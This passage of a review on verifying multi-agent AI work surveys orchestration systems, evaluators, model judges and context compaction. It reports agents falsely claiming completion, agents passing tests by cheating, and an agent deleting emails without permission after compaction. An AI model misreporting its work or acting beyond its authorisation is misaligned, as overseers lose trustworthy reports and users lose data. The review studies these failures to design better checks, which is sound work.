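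Repeating an action can also do harm. If an agent is unsure whether an earlier operation took effect, *Work Agents* advises inspecting the current state before trying again, especially if the operation sends a message. Otherwise, a repair to the checkout could email a customer two receipts.

The stopping rule matters because a loop that ends without success can look like one that succeeded. In Deng and colleagues' system, if the findings suggest that the current plan can't answer the question, the planner saves the supported evidence and builds a new plan from the original task, up to a fixed number of times. If the budget runs out first, the system writes an answer from the evidence it has and lists the unresolved requirements.

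### Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration

*Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes VMAO, a market research system that plans, executes, verifies and replans before it writes an answer. A planner divides the user's question into sub-questions, notes which depend on others, and writes criteria for a complete answer to each. Specialised agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 then search internal documents, the web and financial data, with up to three agents working at once.

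A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, judges completeness. For each sub-question, it rates the result as complete, partial or incomplete, gives a score from 0 to 1, and lists missing aspects and contradictions. It also recommends whether to accept the result, retry or escalate.

These verdicts trigger replanning. The system retries every incomplete sub-question and merges the new findings with the earlier ones. If overall completeness is between 0.5 and 0.8, the replanner adds sub-questions to fill the gaps. If sources contradict each other, it adds searches aimed at different sources.

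After each round of verification, the loop ends if any of five conditions holds:

- 80% of the sub-questions have adequate answers.
- Confidence is at least 75% and half of the work is complete.
- The latest round improved the results by less than 5%.
- The run has used up its budget of one million tokens.
- The system has completed three rounds.

More than 75% of the questions ended under one of the last three conditions, so VMAO usually wrote its answer because progress had slowed or it had reached a limit, rather than because the verifier had found enough of the work complete. Even the first condition lets the system proceed with two of ten sub-questions unanswered, although the final answer has a field for listing gaps.

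VMAO also checks less of the combined result than Zhang and colleagues describe. They write that the verifier evaluates whether the agents' collective results satisfy the original query. But in the simplified prompt they print, the verifier receives one sub-question, its criteria, its result and any results it depends on, without the original query. The replanner does receive the query and all the results, so it could notice that no sub-question covers some part of the query.

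VMAO writes the final answer after the loop and does not check it afterward. If two independent sub-questions produced the conflicting market-share figures, the verifier would check each figure separately and could accept both. The replanner, if the run reached it, would receive both and might detect the conflict. Otherwise, only the step that writes the answer could catch it. VMAO is therefore closer to a set of handoff judges with a shared replanner than to the procedure above.

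### VMAO's results and who graded them

Zhang and colleagues compared VMAO with two simpler systems, a single agent and a static pipeline, on 25 market research questions chosen by experts. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same tools. The single agent had every tool and decided for itself how to use them. The static pipeline sent each question through a fixed sequence of agents without verification or replanning, so it is the closer of the two to VMAO without its check.

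| System | Completeness (1–5) | Source quality (1–5) | Average tokens | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3.1 | 2.6 | 100,000 | 165 seconds |
| Static pipeline | 3.5 | 3.2 | 350,000 | 420 seconds |
| VMAO | 4.2 | 4.1 | 850,000 | 900 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.5 first graded the answers using a written rubric. Human experts in the field then reviewed its scores and changed fewer than 15% of them, typically by half a point. Zhang and colleagues see this as reasonable agreement, but it is weak evidence that the experts would have given similar scores on their own, because they started from the model's scores.

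A bigger problem is that Claude Opus 4.5 both verified VMAO's results and graded its final answers. VMAO had up to three rounds to make its results more complete by Opus's assessment before Opus graded the answers for completeness. Neither of the other systems had this advantage. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grader and the agents may share biases, since Opus and Sonnet belong to the same model family. They report no confidence intervals.

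Zhang and colleagues scored completeness rather than accuracy because questions such as why customer satisfaction fell can have several valid answers. They acknowledge that the verifier can confirm only that a claim is present and has a source, not that it is true. The verifier may also accept a well-sourced but irrelevant answer if the planner worded the sub-question badly.

VMAO's largest gain in completeness over the single agent, 53%, came on broad strategy questions, but there were only five of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to aspects that the first plan was bound to miss. Across the study, however, most replanning actions retried incomplete sub-questions, often after a tool had failed or a search had found too little. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from repairing individual parts, which a check at each handoff could also have prompted.

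### Anthropic's research system and its list of features

Agent developers' published accounts of long runs describe real projects in more detail than most papers do, but much of their evidence is what an engineer saw while building the system.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that sends workers to investigate different aspects of a question, combines their findings and decides whether more research is needed. According to a summary by ZenML, a maker of machine-learning software, workers without detailed task descriptions duplicated each other's work, left gaps or missed necessary information. This is an engineering observation. In response, Anthropic taught the lead agent to include an objective, an output format and clear boundaries in each assignment.

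Anthropic also reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Because this compares a team with one agent, it can't show what the lead agent's check contributed. Anthropic warned in the same post that such systems were a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, which is where combining the parts is most likely to introduce faults.

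Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) describes a design for software projects too long for one session. A harness is the program and instructions that surround a model and keep it working. Each new session starts with no memory of the last, so an agent has to use the files to find out what remains to be done.

Anthropic's solution was to have an agent write down the requirements for the whole application before building it. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the agent saved a list of features to a file in the first session. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, each with detailed test steps and marked "not passing". The list was in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to accidentally overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text.

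For the checkout, such a file might include "a French-speaking customer receives the receipt in French", with the steps for testing it. That entry would stay "not passing" no matter how many workers reported that they were done. But an agent writes the list, and that agent can leave out the same requirement that an orchestrator leaves out of its assignments.

A summary of the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* presents the test steps as a remedy for false positives, which are features an agent wrongly counts as working. The coding agents also had to use the application through a real browser, as a person would. The browser tool had trouble with some elements, such as pop-up alerts, so if the checkout refused a second discount code through one, the agent might not see the refusal.

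### A separate evaluator for complete applications

Anthropic's next account, *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 24 March 2026), reports that applications from the earlier harnesses often looked impressive but still had bugs when someone tried to use them. Rajasekaran therefore added the separate evaluator mentioned earlier, which operates the application in a browser and tests the database and the interfaces between parts.

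Before writing any code for a feature, the generator agreed with the evaluator on a contract that defined "done". The contract for a level editor had 27 criteria. The evaluator then graded the result on functionality, visual design, code quality and how fully developed the product was. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the work went back to the generator with detailed feedback.

Anthropic compared this three-agent design with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, on one request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program had the expected editors, and its characters appeared on the screen, but they didn't respond to the controls. The code that defined the characters did not connect properly to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. The game in the three-agent design's program was playable, although one level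 had a wall too high to jump over.

This comparison has one run per design, and the three-agent run cost over 20 times as much. Its planner had also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. The evaluator's logs show that it found specific faults, but we can't tell from this comparison how much it contributed to the working game.

When Claude Opus 4.6 became available, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into separately graded features and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. This time, the builder worked for over two hours on a browser-based music production program before the first check. The evaluator praised the design but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound.

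A reviewer who looked at a screenshot could easily approve that button. But most of these faults were unfinished features rather than conflicts between parts, so a thorough test of each feature might also have caught them. The evaluator compared the program with the planner's specification, which was much longer than the user's one-line request. Because Claude can't hear, it could not judge whether the music sounded good.

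The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning before its judgments were reasonable. In early runs, it found real problems but then judged them minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially. Even after tuning, it missed bugs in parts of the application it had not explored thoroughly.

### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

Cursor, which makes a code editor, used hundreds of agents at once to build a web browser. Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that agents with equal roles had avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and that none had taken responsibility for a complete, working feature. Cursor then separated planners from workers and added a judge, which decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin says these changes solved most of the coordination problems, but he gives no figures for the judge alone.

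Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) gives a longer history of the same work. The version with the judge was too rigid because it had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor next gave planning and execution to one agent, the executor. It also removed the judge to keep the system simple, since agents seemed reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do.

The executor later declared the work complete too early and failed to merge the workers' changes properly. Lin blames the number of jobs the executor had at once, from planning and reviewing code to deciding when to stop, though the failures could also be read as evidence for keeping a judge. Cursor solved the problem by dividing up responsibility for the plan. In the final design, one planner is responsible for the user's whole request and can pass parts of it to other planners. Workers report their results, along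 with any concerns and deviations, to the planner that gave them the task.

Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent responsible for merging and quality control, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring perfectly correct code before every change caused similar delays, because a single typo could stop the whole system and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady error rate. Lin suggests that such a system needs a final pass in which an agent repairs a snapshot of the code before release, but he reports no results for one.

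One fault was visible only in the project as a whole. The agents used some outside libraries despite instructions to build the browser from scratch. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries, which fixed the problem. As with Anthropic's research system, the improvement came from clearer instructions rather than a better check.

A third post, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (12 February 2026), does compare agents in real use. Agents that worked from a plan and checked each other's work submitted much larger code changes than Cursor's other agents, and developers accepted them at a comparable rate. A developer's acceptance is a better sign that the work is complete than an agent's own claim. But the users also approved the plan before work began, and an accepted change may still miss part of the original goal.

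### What else changed along with the check

In each of these comparisons, the system with the check also had other advantages.

| System with the check | Compared with | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| VMAO | A single agent | Division into sub-questions, specialised agents, retries, 8.5 times the tokens |
| VMAO | A static pipeline | A plan for each question, retries, 2.4 times the tokens |
| Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator | A single agent | A detailed specification, agreed contracts, repeated repairs, over 20 times the cost |
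| Cursor's planners, workers and judge | Agents with equal roles | Separate planning, a narrower job for each agent, a fresh start in every cycle |

The modified ChatDev, whose CTO agent had to confirm the result, has the same problem because it also allowed more rounds of work. Extra tokens alone could explain a good part of some gains. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's 2025 post, reports that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on web-browsing evaluations. That is a correlation on one type of task, but it may apply to VMAO, which also spends most of its tokens on agents that search and process results.

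A fair test would keep the plan, the models and the budget the same. One version would check the merged result and use the findings to guide repairs, while another would make the same number of repair attempts without those findings. Both would then be scored on tests that neither had access to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test verification and replanning separately, and leave this to future work. Deng and colleagues did test the effect of rebuilding the plan and report that it helps, but rebuilding also adds another round of research.

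Rajasekaran came closest to this among the developers. He first tried to simplify the harness by removing several components at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which component had mattered. He then removed one at a time and concluded that the evaluator was still useful for work at the edge of what the model could do alone, but unnecessary overhead for easier work. He based this on his own review of the results, and the post gives no scores for versions with and without the evaluator.

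## When should completion be decided by running the result, and when by a model's judgment?

An orchestrator can decide whether work is complete using an executable check or a model judge's opinion. Rajasekaran's evaluator provided both, operating each application in a browser and giving an opinion on the design.

Executable checks are useful because their results depend on what the work does, however a worker's report describes it. For example, a test that enters the discount code in the merged checkout gets a total of minus 450 euros. If the program and its data stay the same, the test normally gives the same result each time, so the orchestrator can rerun it after a repair to see whether the repair helped. MetaGPT's programs needed fewer manual corrections once an agent ran them instead of only reading them.

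But someone has to write the test first, and some requirements are hard to turn into one. Suppose the shop owner wants customers to understand why the checkout refused a second code. A program can confirm that a message appeared, but only a reader can judge whether it makes sense. A model judge can read that message, along with thousands of other results that nobody has time to inspect. It can also accept a good solution that the test writer didn't foresee, such as a French receipt with an unexpected subject line.

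### Waiting for a file to arrive

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared several ways of deciding whether a task was complete on Onedata, a live data service that links storage sites run by different operators. A change at one site takes time to reach the others. In the placement task, an agent had to copy a file to a second site and confirm that it had arrived. In the deletion task, it had to remove a file from every site. Seven models attempted each task eight times, for 56 runs per condition.

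Before each run, an operator set a condition and a deadline of 30 seconds. For placement, the condition was that the second site had to hold as many bytes as the original file. A separate program read the state of the service every three seconds until the deadline. The agent never saw these readings and couldn't influence them. The program returned "fulfilled", "violated" or, if it lacked enough readable evidence, "not determined".

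In the first set of placement runs, the service was healthy and nothing stopped an agent from declaring success. The file failed to arrive in time in 23 of the 56 runs. Agents falsely reported completion in 21 of those 23, which is 91% of the failed runs and 38% of all runs.

Nearly all these agents had checked something before they reported. In six runs, the agent saw that the file was missing and reported success anyway. In five, it treated the successful submission of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and in four it mistook a whole folder's total size for the file's size. One agent didn't check. In the remaining five, the file arrived late, though a separate count in the paper gives four late arrivals. Under a longer deadline, the late arrivals would not count as violations, but in 19 of the 23 violations the file never arrived while the program was monitoring for it.

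Orzechowski and colleagues then applied five completion policies to the recorded runs. They also tested placement with a 35-second delay in the transfer path, which made the deadline impossible to meet.

| Policy | Placement: false acceptances, of 23 violations | Placement: false rejections, of 33 successes | Delayed placement: false acceptances, of 56 violations | Deletion: false acceptances, of 16 violations |
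|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the agent's report | 21 (91%) | 9 (27%) | 37 (66%) | 12 (75%) |
| Accept unless a call fails or a health alarm sounds | 14 (61%) | 1 (3%) | 47 (84%) | 11 (69%) |
| Model judge reads the transcript | 0 | 20 (61%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Read the state once, when the agent reports | 1 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 9 (56%) |
| Read the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the researchers used that policy as the standard for the other four. That policy also catches only the failures its condition tests for, so a copy with the right number of bytes but damaged contents would pass.

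The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the agent's actions and final answer but not the service. It almost never accepted a violation, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful placements. Four of those 20 were answers that the scoring program couldn't interpret. On deletion, it accepted none of the 40 successful runs, so its lack of false acceptances there doesn't show that it could tell successes from violations. These results are little evidence of how a judge would do with access to the storage sites.

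A single reading of the state was nearly perfect for checking placement, but it accepted more than half of the failed deletions as successful. Changes spread gradually between the sites, so an executable check has to be timed correctly, in addition to reading the right state.

### What happened when the reading became a gate

In a new set of runs, the system withheld the agent's completion report until the readings met the condition. If they didn't, the system checked the record. It called the agent again with the correct target if the agent had never made a valid request, or waited and read the state again if the request was valid but the transfer was slow. It allowed up to three cycles and two minutes.

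All 56 placement runs on the healthy service ended with the file in place, although 29 first attempts had failed. With the delay, every first attempt missed its deadline. Of these runs, 53 recovered and three ended with a statement that the system couldn't verify the result. Later readings did not contradict any of the 109 placements or 50 deletions that the gate accepted. For the two models with itemised bills, the gate raised the cost of running the model by between 5% and 17%.

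The extra attempts and the correct target both contributed to this result. But a system that relied on the agents' reports would have had no reason to retry most of the failed runs. In a related experiment, Orzechowski and colleagues told the agents the exact condition and deadline in advance. Violations fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

The operator's conditions came from a template for each of the two tasks. The study didn't include conditions derived from users' free-form requests, which are what an orchestrator usually receives.

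### The wrong map that passed the image check

Huang, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns*, studied what happens when a check examines a real effect but verifies too little about it. They built three small systems for updating business records, passing files between agents, and publishing maps. No language model took part. Programs supplied the agents' actions, including deliberate mistakes, so the experiment tests the checks, not how often agents go wrong.

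The researchers counted three outcomes separately. In an accepted completion, the system reports success and the result is right. In a false success, it reports success and the result is wrong. In a correct refusal, it stops when it should, such as when the update is unauthorised. If refusals counted as completions, a system that rejected everything could score well on scenarios that call for a refusal.

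The experiment produced 2,160 records, from three systems, 12 scenarios per system, ten variants of each scenario and six setups. The ten variants always had the same outcome, so the evidence amounts to 36 scenarios rather than thousands of independent trials. Most contain a planted fault, which means the counts are not estimates of failure rates in practice. These are the results for maps:

| Setup | Correct map published | Correct refusal or stop | False success |
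|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check nor recovery | 1 of 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Check on the published map | 1 of 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Retries and repairs, no check | 2 of 12 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 8 of 12 | 3 | 1 |

Adding retries without a check increased the number of false successes from eight to ten. In two scenarios, publication at first failed visibly, but the retries got past the error and the system reported success with a faulty map that nothing had checked. An orchestrator that restarts a worker until the worker reports "done" runs the same risk.

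The check requests the published map as a user's program would. It looks at the status code, the file type, any error text and the image itself, and it rejects an image that is a single colour. These conditions came from real failures. An engineer who contributed a case to the study had seen a map server return an error message with a success status code.

In the one scenario that still got past the check, the image was a valid, detailed map made from the wrong source. It passed because it loaded and wasn't blank. The scoring program, which had a record of the image that belonged to the source, recorded a false success. More retries couldn't have helped, because the check was given no information about which map the user wanted. In the checkout, a test that looks for any non-empty receipt in the customer's inbox would also wrongly pass if the receipt listed someone else's order.

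With both parts switched on, the other two systems also had one false success each. One updated the wrong business record because the trusted input named that record. The other accepted an altered file because the list of expected checksums had been altered to match. A model judge given both the map and the request might detect the wrong region, but Huang and colleagues didn't test one.

### Tests that reject correct work

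SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports and feature requests. An agent sees the report and the code and writes a patch, which is accepted if it passes hidden tests taken from the fix the project's developers adopted. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from problems that software engineers had screened for unfair tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited problems.

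| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions |
| The tests cover behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix resolved three reports, the description includes one, and the tests check all three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

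In both examples, an agent could do everything the description asked and still fail. A worker in a multi-agent system faces the same problem when the tests come from an orchestrator's plan that differs from the assignment the worker was given.

The 59.4% covers only problems that models failed repeatedly, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures, so it cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, which would be 16.4% of the benchmark if the 362 problems outside that set had no flaws. The research organisation Epoch AI puts the share of flawed problems lower, at 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had merged the original fixes. The two groups may also have had different standards for what counts as a flaw.

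OpenAI found another problem with such tests. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced it. A test that checks for an unstated detail can reject a capable programmer's work and pass a model that saw that detail in training.

### Tests that accept unsuitable work

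Tests also pass patches that a project's maintainers would reject. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by agents from 2024 and 2025 without knowing who had written them. They would have merged only about half of the agent patches that had passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, as they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after the review.

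An agent can also pass a test by cheating, and someone must then decide whether that pass counts. For example, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. If a model cheats on some tasks, the estimate depends on whether the runs it passed by cheating count as successes. An agent can't persuade an executable check with words, but if it can access the test or guess what it checks, it may pass without doing the work.

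### How often model judges are wrong about finished work

The best recent figures for judges come from a study of phone agents. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 runs on Android apps, 492 as successes and 439 as failures. They then tested 30 judges, each pairing one of six methods with one of five models. The table shows the error rates for six of these judges, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

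| Method and model | Accuracy | False acceptance (share of failed runs) | False rejection (share of successful runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
| Simple method, GPT-5-mini | 90.8% | 14% | 5% |
| AgentRewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 13% | 13% |
| SPA-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 8% | 22% |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
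| A3 with sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 6% | 36% |

The last two judges are almost equally accurate, but they make different errors. An orchestrator using the Qwen judge would let two in five failures through, while one using the A3 judge would send back more than a third of the good work. Even the most accurate judge accepted 15% of the failed runs.

The simple method gives the model the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots. The more elaborate methods, which split the task into sub-goals or add questions about side effects, did not consistently do better.

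Wang and colleagues also compared a judge with executable checks on tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the source benchmarks. The benchmark's own programs, which inspect the state of the phone, agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time, and a GPT-5-mini judge agreed 92.2% of the time. The gap is small, and the programs needed separate engineering for every task. Where no such programs exist, a judge with good screenshots is a reasonable substitute.

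The human labels are imperfect too. Pairs of annotators in this study initially agreed on 88.4% of the runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs from another collection that annotators had marked as successful and judged eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the task was to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent picked one pictured with a mobile screenshot.

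*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports much lower error rates for a judge of agents that use both graphical programs and the command line. Three annotators rechecked 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected, without seeing its scores. Only 5 of the acceptances were wrong, all of them partial successes, and 25 of the rejections were wrong. But these are shares of the judge's verdicts, not of the failed or successful runs. They imply that the judge accepts about 1% of failed runs if it accepts half of all runs, and about 9% if it accepts 90% of all runs, because far fewer runs would then have failed.

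### Judges facing a confident false report

Judging is harder when every failure comes with a claim of success. Advani tested how well five models, acting as judges, could tell false successes from real ones in 295 customer-service conversations. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect judge.

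The best judge scored 0.64. Changes such as adding a checklist, reviewing turn by turn, or removing the agent's closing message didn't raise any judge above 0.65. Neither did giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent hadn't had. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, so newer models may do better.

A simple classifier trained on word patterns in earlier runs did far better. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it became much less accurate when moved between airline and retail tasks without new examples. It is useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but it can't decide whether a task is complete.

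These results are much worse than those for phone agents, but the settings differ. The phone judges saw screenshots, which often show the result itself, while the customer-service judges read a log of messages and tool outputs. The phone runs also included failures of every kind, while the only failures in Advani's test were ones the agent had presented as successes. An orchestrator reading workers' reports is usually closer to Advani's setting.

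### Dividing the requirements between tests and judges

Most requests contain some requirements that a program can check and some that it can't. For the checkout, the final check could divide them as follows:

| Requirement | Evidence from running the checkout | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| A five-euro code reduces a 50-euro basket to 45 euros | The total on the page | Program |
| The customer can use only one code | The total after a second code | Program |
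| The customer gets a receipt for this order | An email with this order number in the test inbox | Program |
| The receipt is in the customer's language | The text of that email | Model judge |
| The customer can tell why the second code was refused | The message on the page | Model judge |

The judge in this arrangement reads the email and the message themselves, not a worker's description of them. Its approval can't override a failed test, so a receipt with a total of minus 450 fails however well it is written.

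Meiklejohn suggests dividing the checks by stage instead of by requirement. The agent looks at screenshots while it works, because that is quick, and a separate agent or an executable check then decides whether the work is complete.

A failed test is sometimes worth rechecking, because many of the tests in OpenAI's audit were unfair. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that sorts recorded failures into real failures, correct work that the checker rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases. Two models labelled 150 runs independently and disagreed about the verdict or the category in 74 of them, which people then had to settle. A model can usefully point out that a test looks wrong, but this much disagreement is a poor basis for letting it overrule the test.

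### Judges that have to look before they rule

The transcript judge in the Onedata experiment could not check whether the file had arrived. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes this as the basic weakness of a judge that receives a fixed set of evidence. A judge that is itself an agent can run the code, inspect the files or open the web page, and use what it finds in its verdict. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared the two designs on 155 tasks and 516 runs in web search, data systems and graphical programs, and the judges that could take these actions did consistently better.

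Even a judge that can read the storage sites could make the same mistakes as the agents in the Onedata experiment. Those agents could read the sites too, and 20 of their 21 false reports came after at least one reading. They read the wrong signal, read too early, or ignored what they found.

An orchestrator could guard against some of this by rejecting any "complete" verdict that doesn't come with a logged reading of the specific file, page or record the user asked about, taken after the last change to the work. A program can enforce that rule without interpreting the task. The judge would still have to interpret the reading, but it could no longer approve the file transfer just because the job was submitted successfully.

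## How can a finished result be traced back to what the user asked for?

A logged reading is only as useful as the condition it tests. If the orchestrator's plan omits the language of the receipt, a judge that inspects every page of the checkout still has no reason to object to a receipt in English. To find that fault, the checker has to compare the merged result with the user's original wording, because other agents may have rewritten the request several times by then.

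### How a request changes on its way to the workers

In the checkout example, the requirement for a receipt might change like this:

| Stage | Text about the receipt |
|---|---|
| Original request | The customer gets a receipt by email in their own language |
| Plan | Build a discount part, a total part and a receipt part |
| Assignment | Email a receipt after payment |
| Worker's report | Receipt email works, tests pass |
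| Orchestrator's summary | All three parts are complete |

The plan drops the language, and the later lines don't conflict with the plan, so checking them against it would find no fault.

Paraphrasing a task can also add a condition to it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that contain an internet address. The model added a requirement that the address come before the date. The pattern passed all 39 of the model's final tests, but the benchmark's grader rejected it.

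On long jobs, the agent may also lose part of the request. When a session nears the limit on how much text the model can read at once (its context window), many agents replace the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Cursor build each new summary on the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more. The agent also writes the summary before it is clear which details a later check will need.

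Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

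In the same study, the compaction methods tested kept an average of only 17% of similar instructions inserted into long conversations. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issue reports.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. If the shop owner had added "don't email real customers while you test", compaction would be more likely to drop that than the request for a receipt. The checker would need the log of the agents' actions to detect a breach of that rule, because the finished checkout looks the same whether or not a customer received a test email.

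### Four remedies, from weakest to strongest

Four remedies build on one another. The order reflects which faults each can expose, not a measured ranking.

The weakest way to trace a result back to the request is to keep the original request word for word. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a coding agent that replaces its earlier history with a summary but leaves the original task unchanged. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that the command-line version of Codex puts the initial context back when it compacts a session.

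Saving the first message doesn't protect instructions that the user adds later. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read only the user's messages, copy lasting instructions into a separate list, and attach that list to each summary. This kept 90% to 95% of the inserted instructions. However, an agent can still ignore an instruction in its context. When the researchers restated the inbox instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.

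The next remedy is to have the agent reread the request before it says the task is done. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose closing checklist includes comparing the result with the original task description. Its developers found that it often ignored vague instructions. When told only to run the "required checks", it skipped the automated code checks in seven of ten tasks that changed code. An orchestrator can make rereading harder to skip by inserting the full request into the prompt for the final check.

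A stronger remedy is to turn the request into a numbered list of conditions, each with the phrase it came from. An agent rereading a sentence can miss the last three words, but those words have their own entry in a list, and the checker must judge each entry. Anthropic's feature list works similarly.

The strongest remedy links each condition to the subtask responsible for it and to evidence from the merged result. Before anyone repairs the checkout, the list would look like this:

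| | Condition from the request | Subtask | Evidence from the merged checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer must sign in to use a code | Discount | The program refuses a code from a visitor who hasn't signed in |
| 2 | The customer can apply one code | Discount | The program refuses a second code |
| 3 | The customer sees the new total | Total | **Failed:** a 50-euro basket with a five-euro code shows minus 450 |
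| 4 | The customer gets a receipt by email | Receipt | An email for the test order arrives |
| 5 | The receipt is in the customer's language | **None** | **None** |

The language requirement has no owner and no evidence. The orchestrator could see the missing owner before any worker starts, when fixing it takes only one extra line in an assignment. Condition 3 had an owner, so the wrong total shows up only in the evidence column. A worker's report of "done" doesn't belong in the last column.

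Different conditions need different evidence. *Interlock* (2026) classifies 99,219 completion criteria by how a checker would test them. For 44% of the criteria, the checker would inspect the delivered content, and for 41% it would recompute a result. For another 11%, it would compare the final state with the initial one, which is how a checker could confirm that the new checkout did not change existing orders. For the remaining 4%, it would match text.

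### Do rereading and checklists improve results?

No study seems to have directly tested rereading the request. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent. They used seven models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The table shows how five of the designs changed the average share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

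| What happens when the agent tries to finish | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| It must reread its changes for mistakes and missed requirements | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| It must run the result and read the output | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| A message says the task is incomplete, without giving a reason | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| A separate critic lists the requirements and tests each one | +6.9 | +6.6 |
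| The same critic also sees the log of the agent's work | +9.5 | +3.9 |

Rereading added only 0.7 points, or about four extra successes in 600 attempts. But the instruction was to reread the changes, not the request, so an agent that had misunderstood the task could review its code with the same misunderstanding.

The message without a reason did better even though it didn't identify what was missing, so some of the benefit of a check may come from making the agent work longer. The designs that rejected work this way cost at least about 1.5 times as much as no check, while those with a critic cost at most 1.25 times as much.

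The critic used a condition list much like the one for the checkout. It started without the agent's conversation in its context, listed every requirement in the task, and weighted each from 1 to 3. It then tested the result against each requirement and returned a verdict with evidence. We can't tell from these gains what the list contributed, because the critic was also a separate model that ran the work and gave specific feedback. The study's other two critic designs also started with a list of requirements, so comparing the four doesn't isolate the list's effect either.

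All these agents worked alone and received the full task. A list might help more in a system where an orchestrator divides and paraphrases the request, but the study didn't test that.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) gives a reason to doubt checklists that agents complete for themselves. In 45 failed tasks from another version of Terminal-Bench, it found 35 closing reports in which the agent said it had verified every specified requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test, and the work then failed the grader's test on that point.

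### How TraceDev links requirements to code

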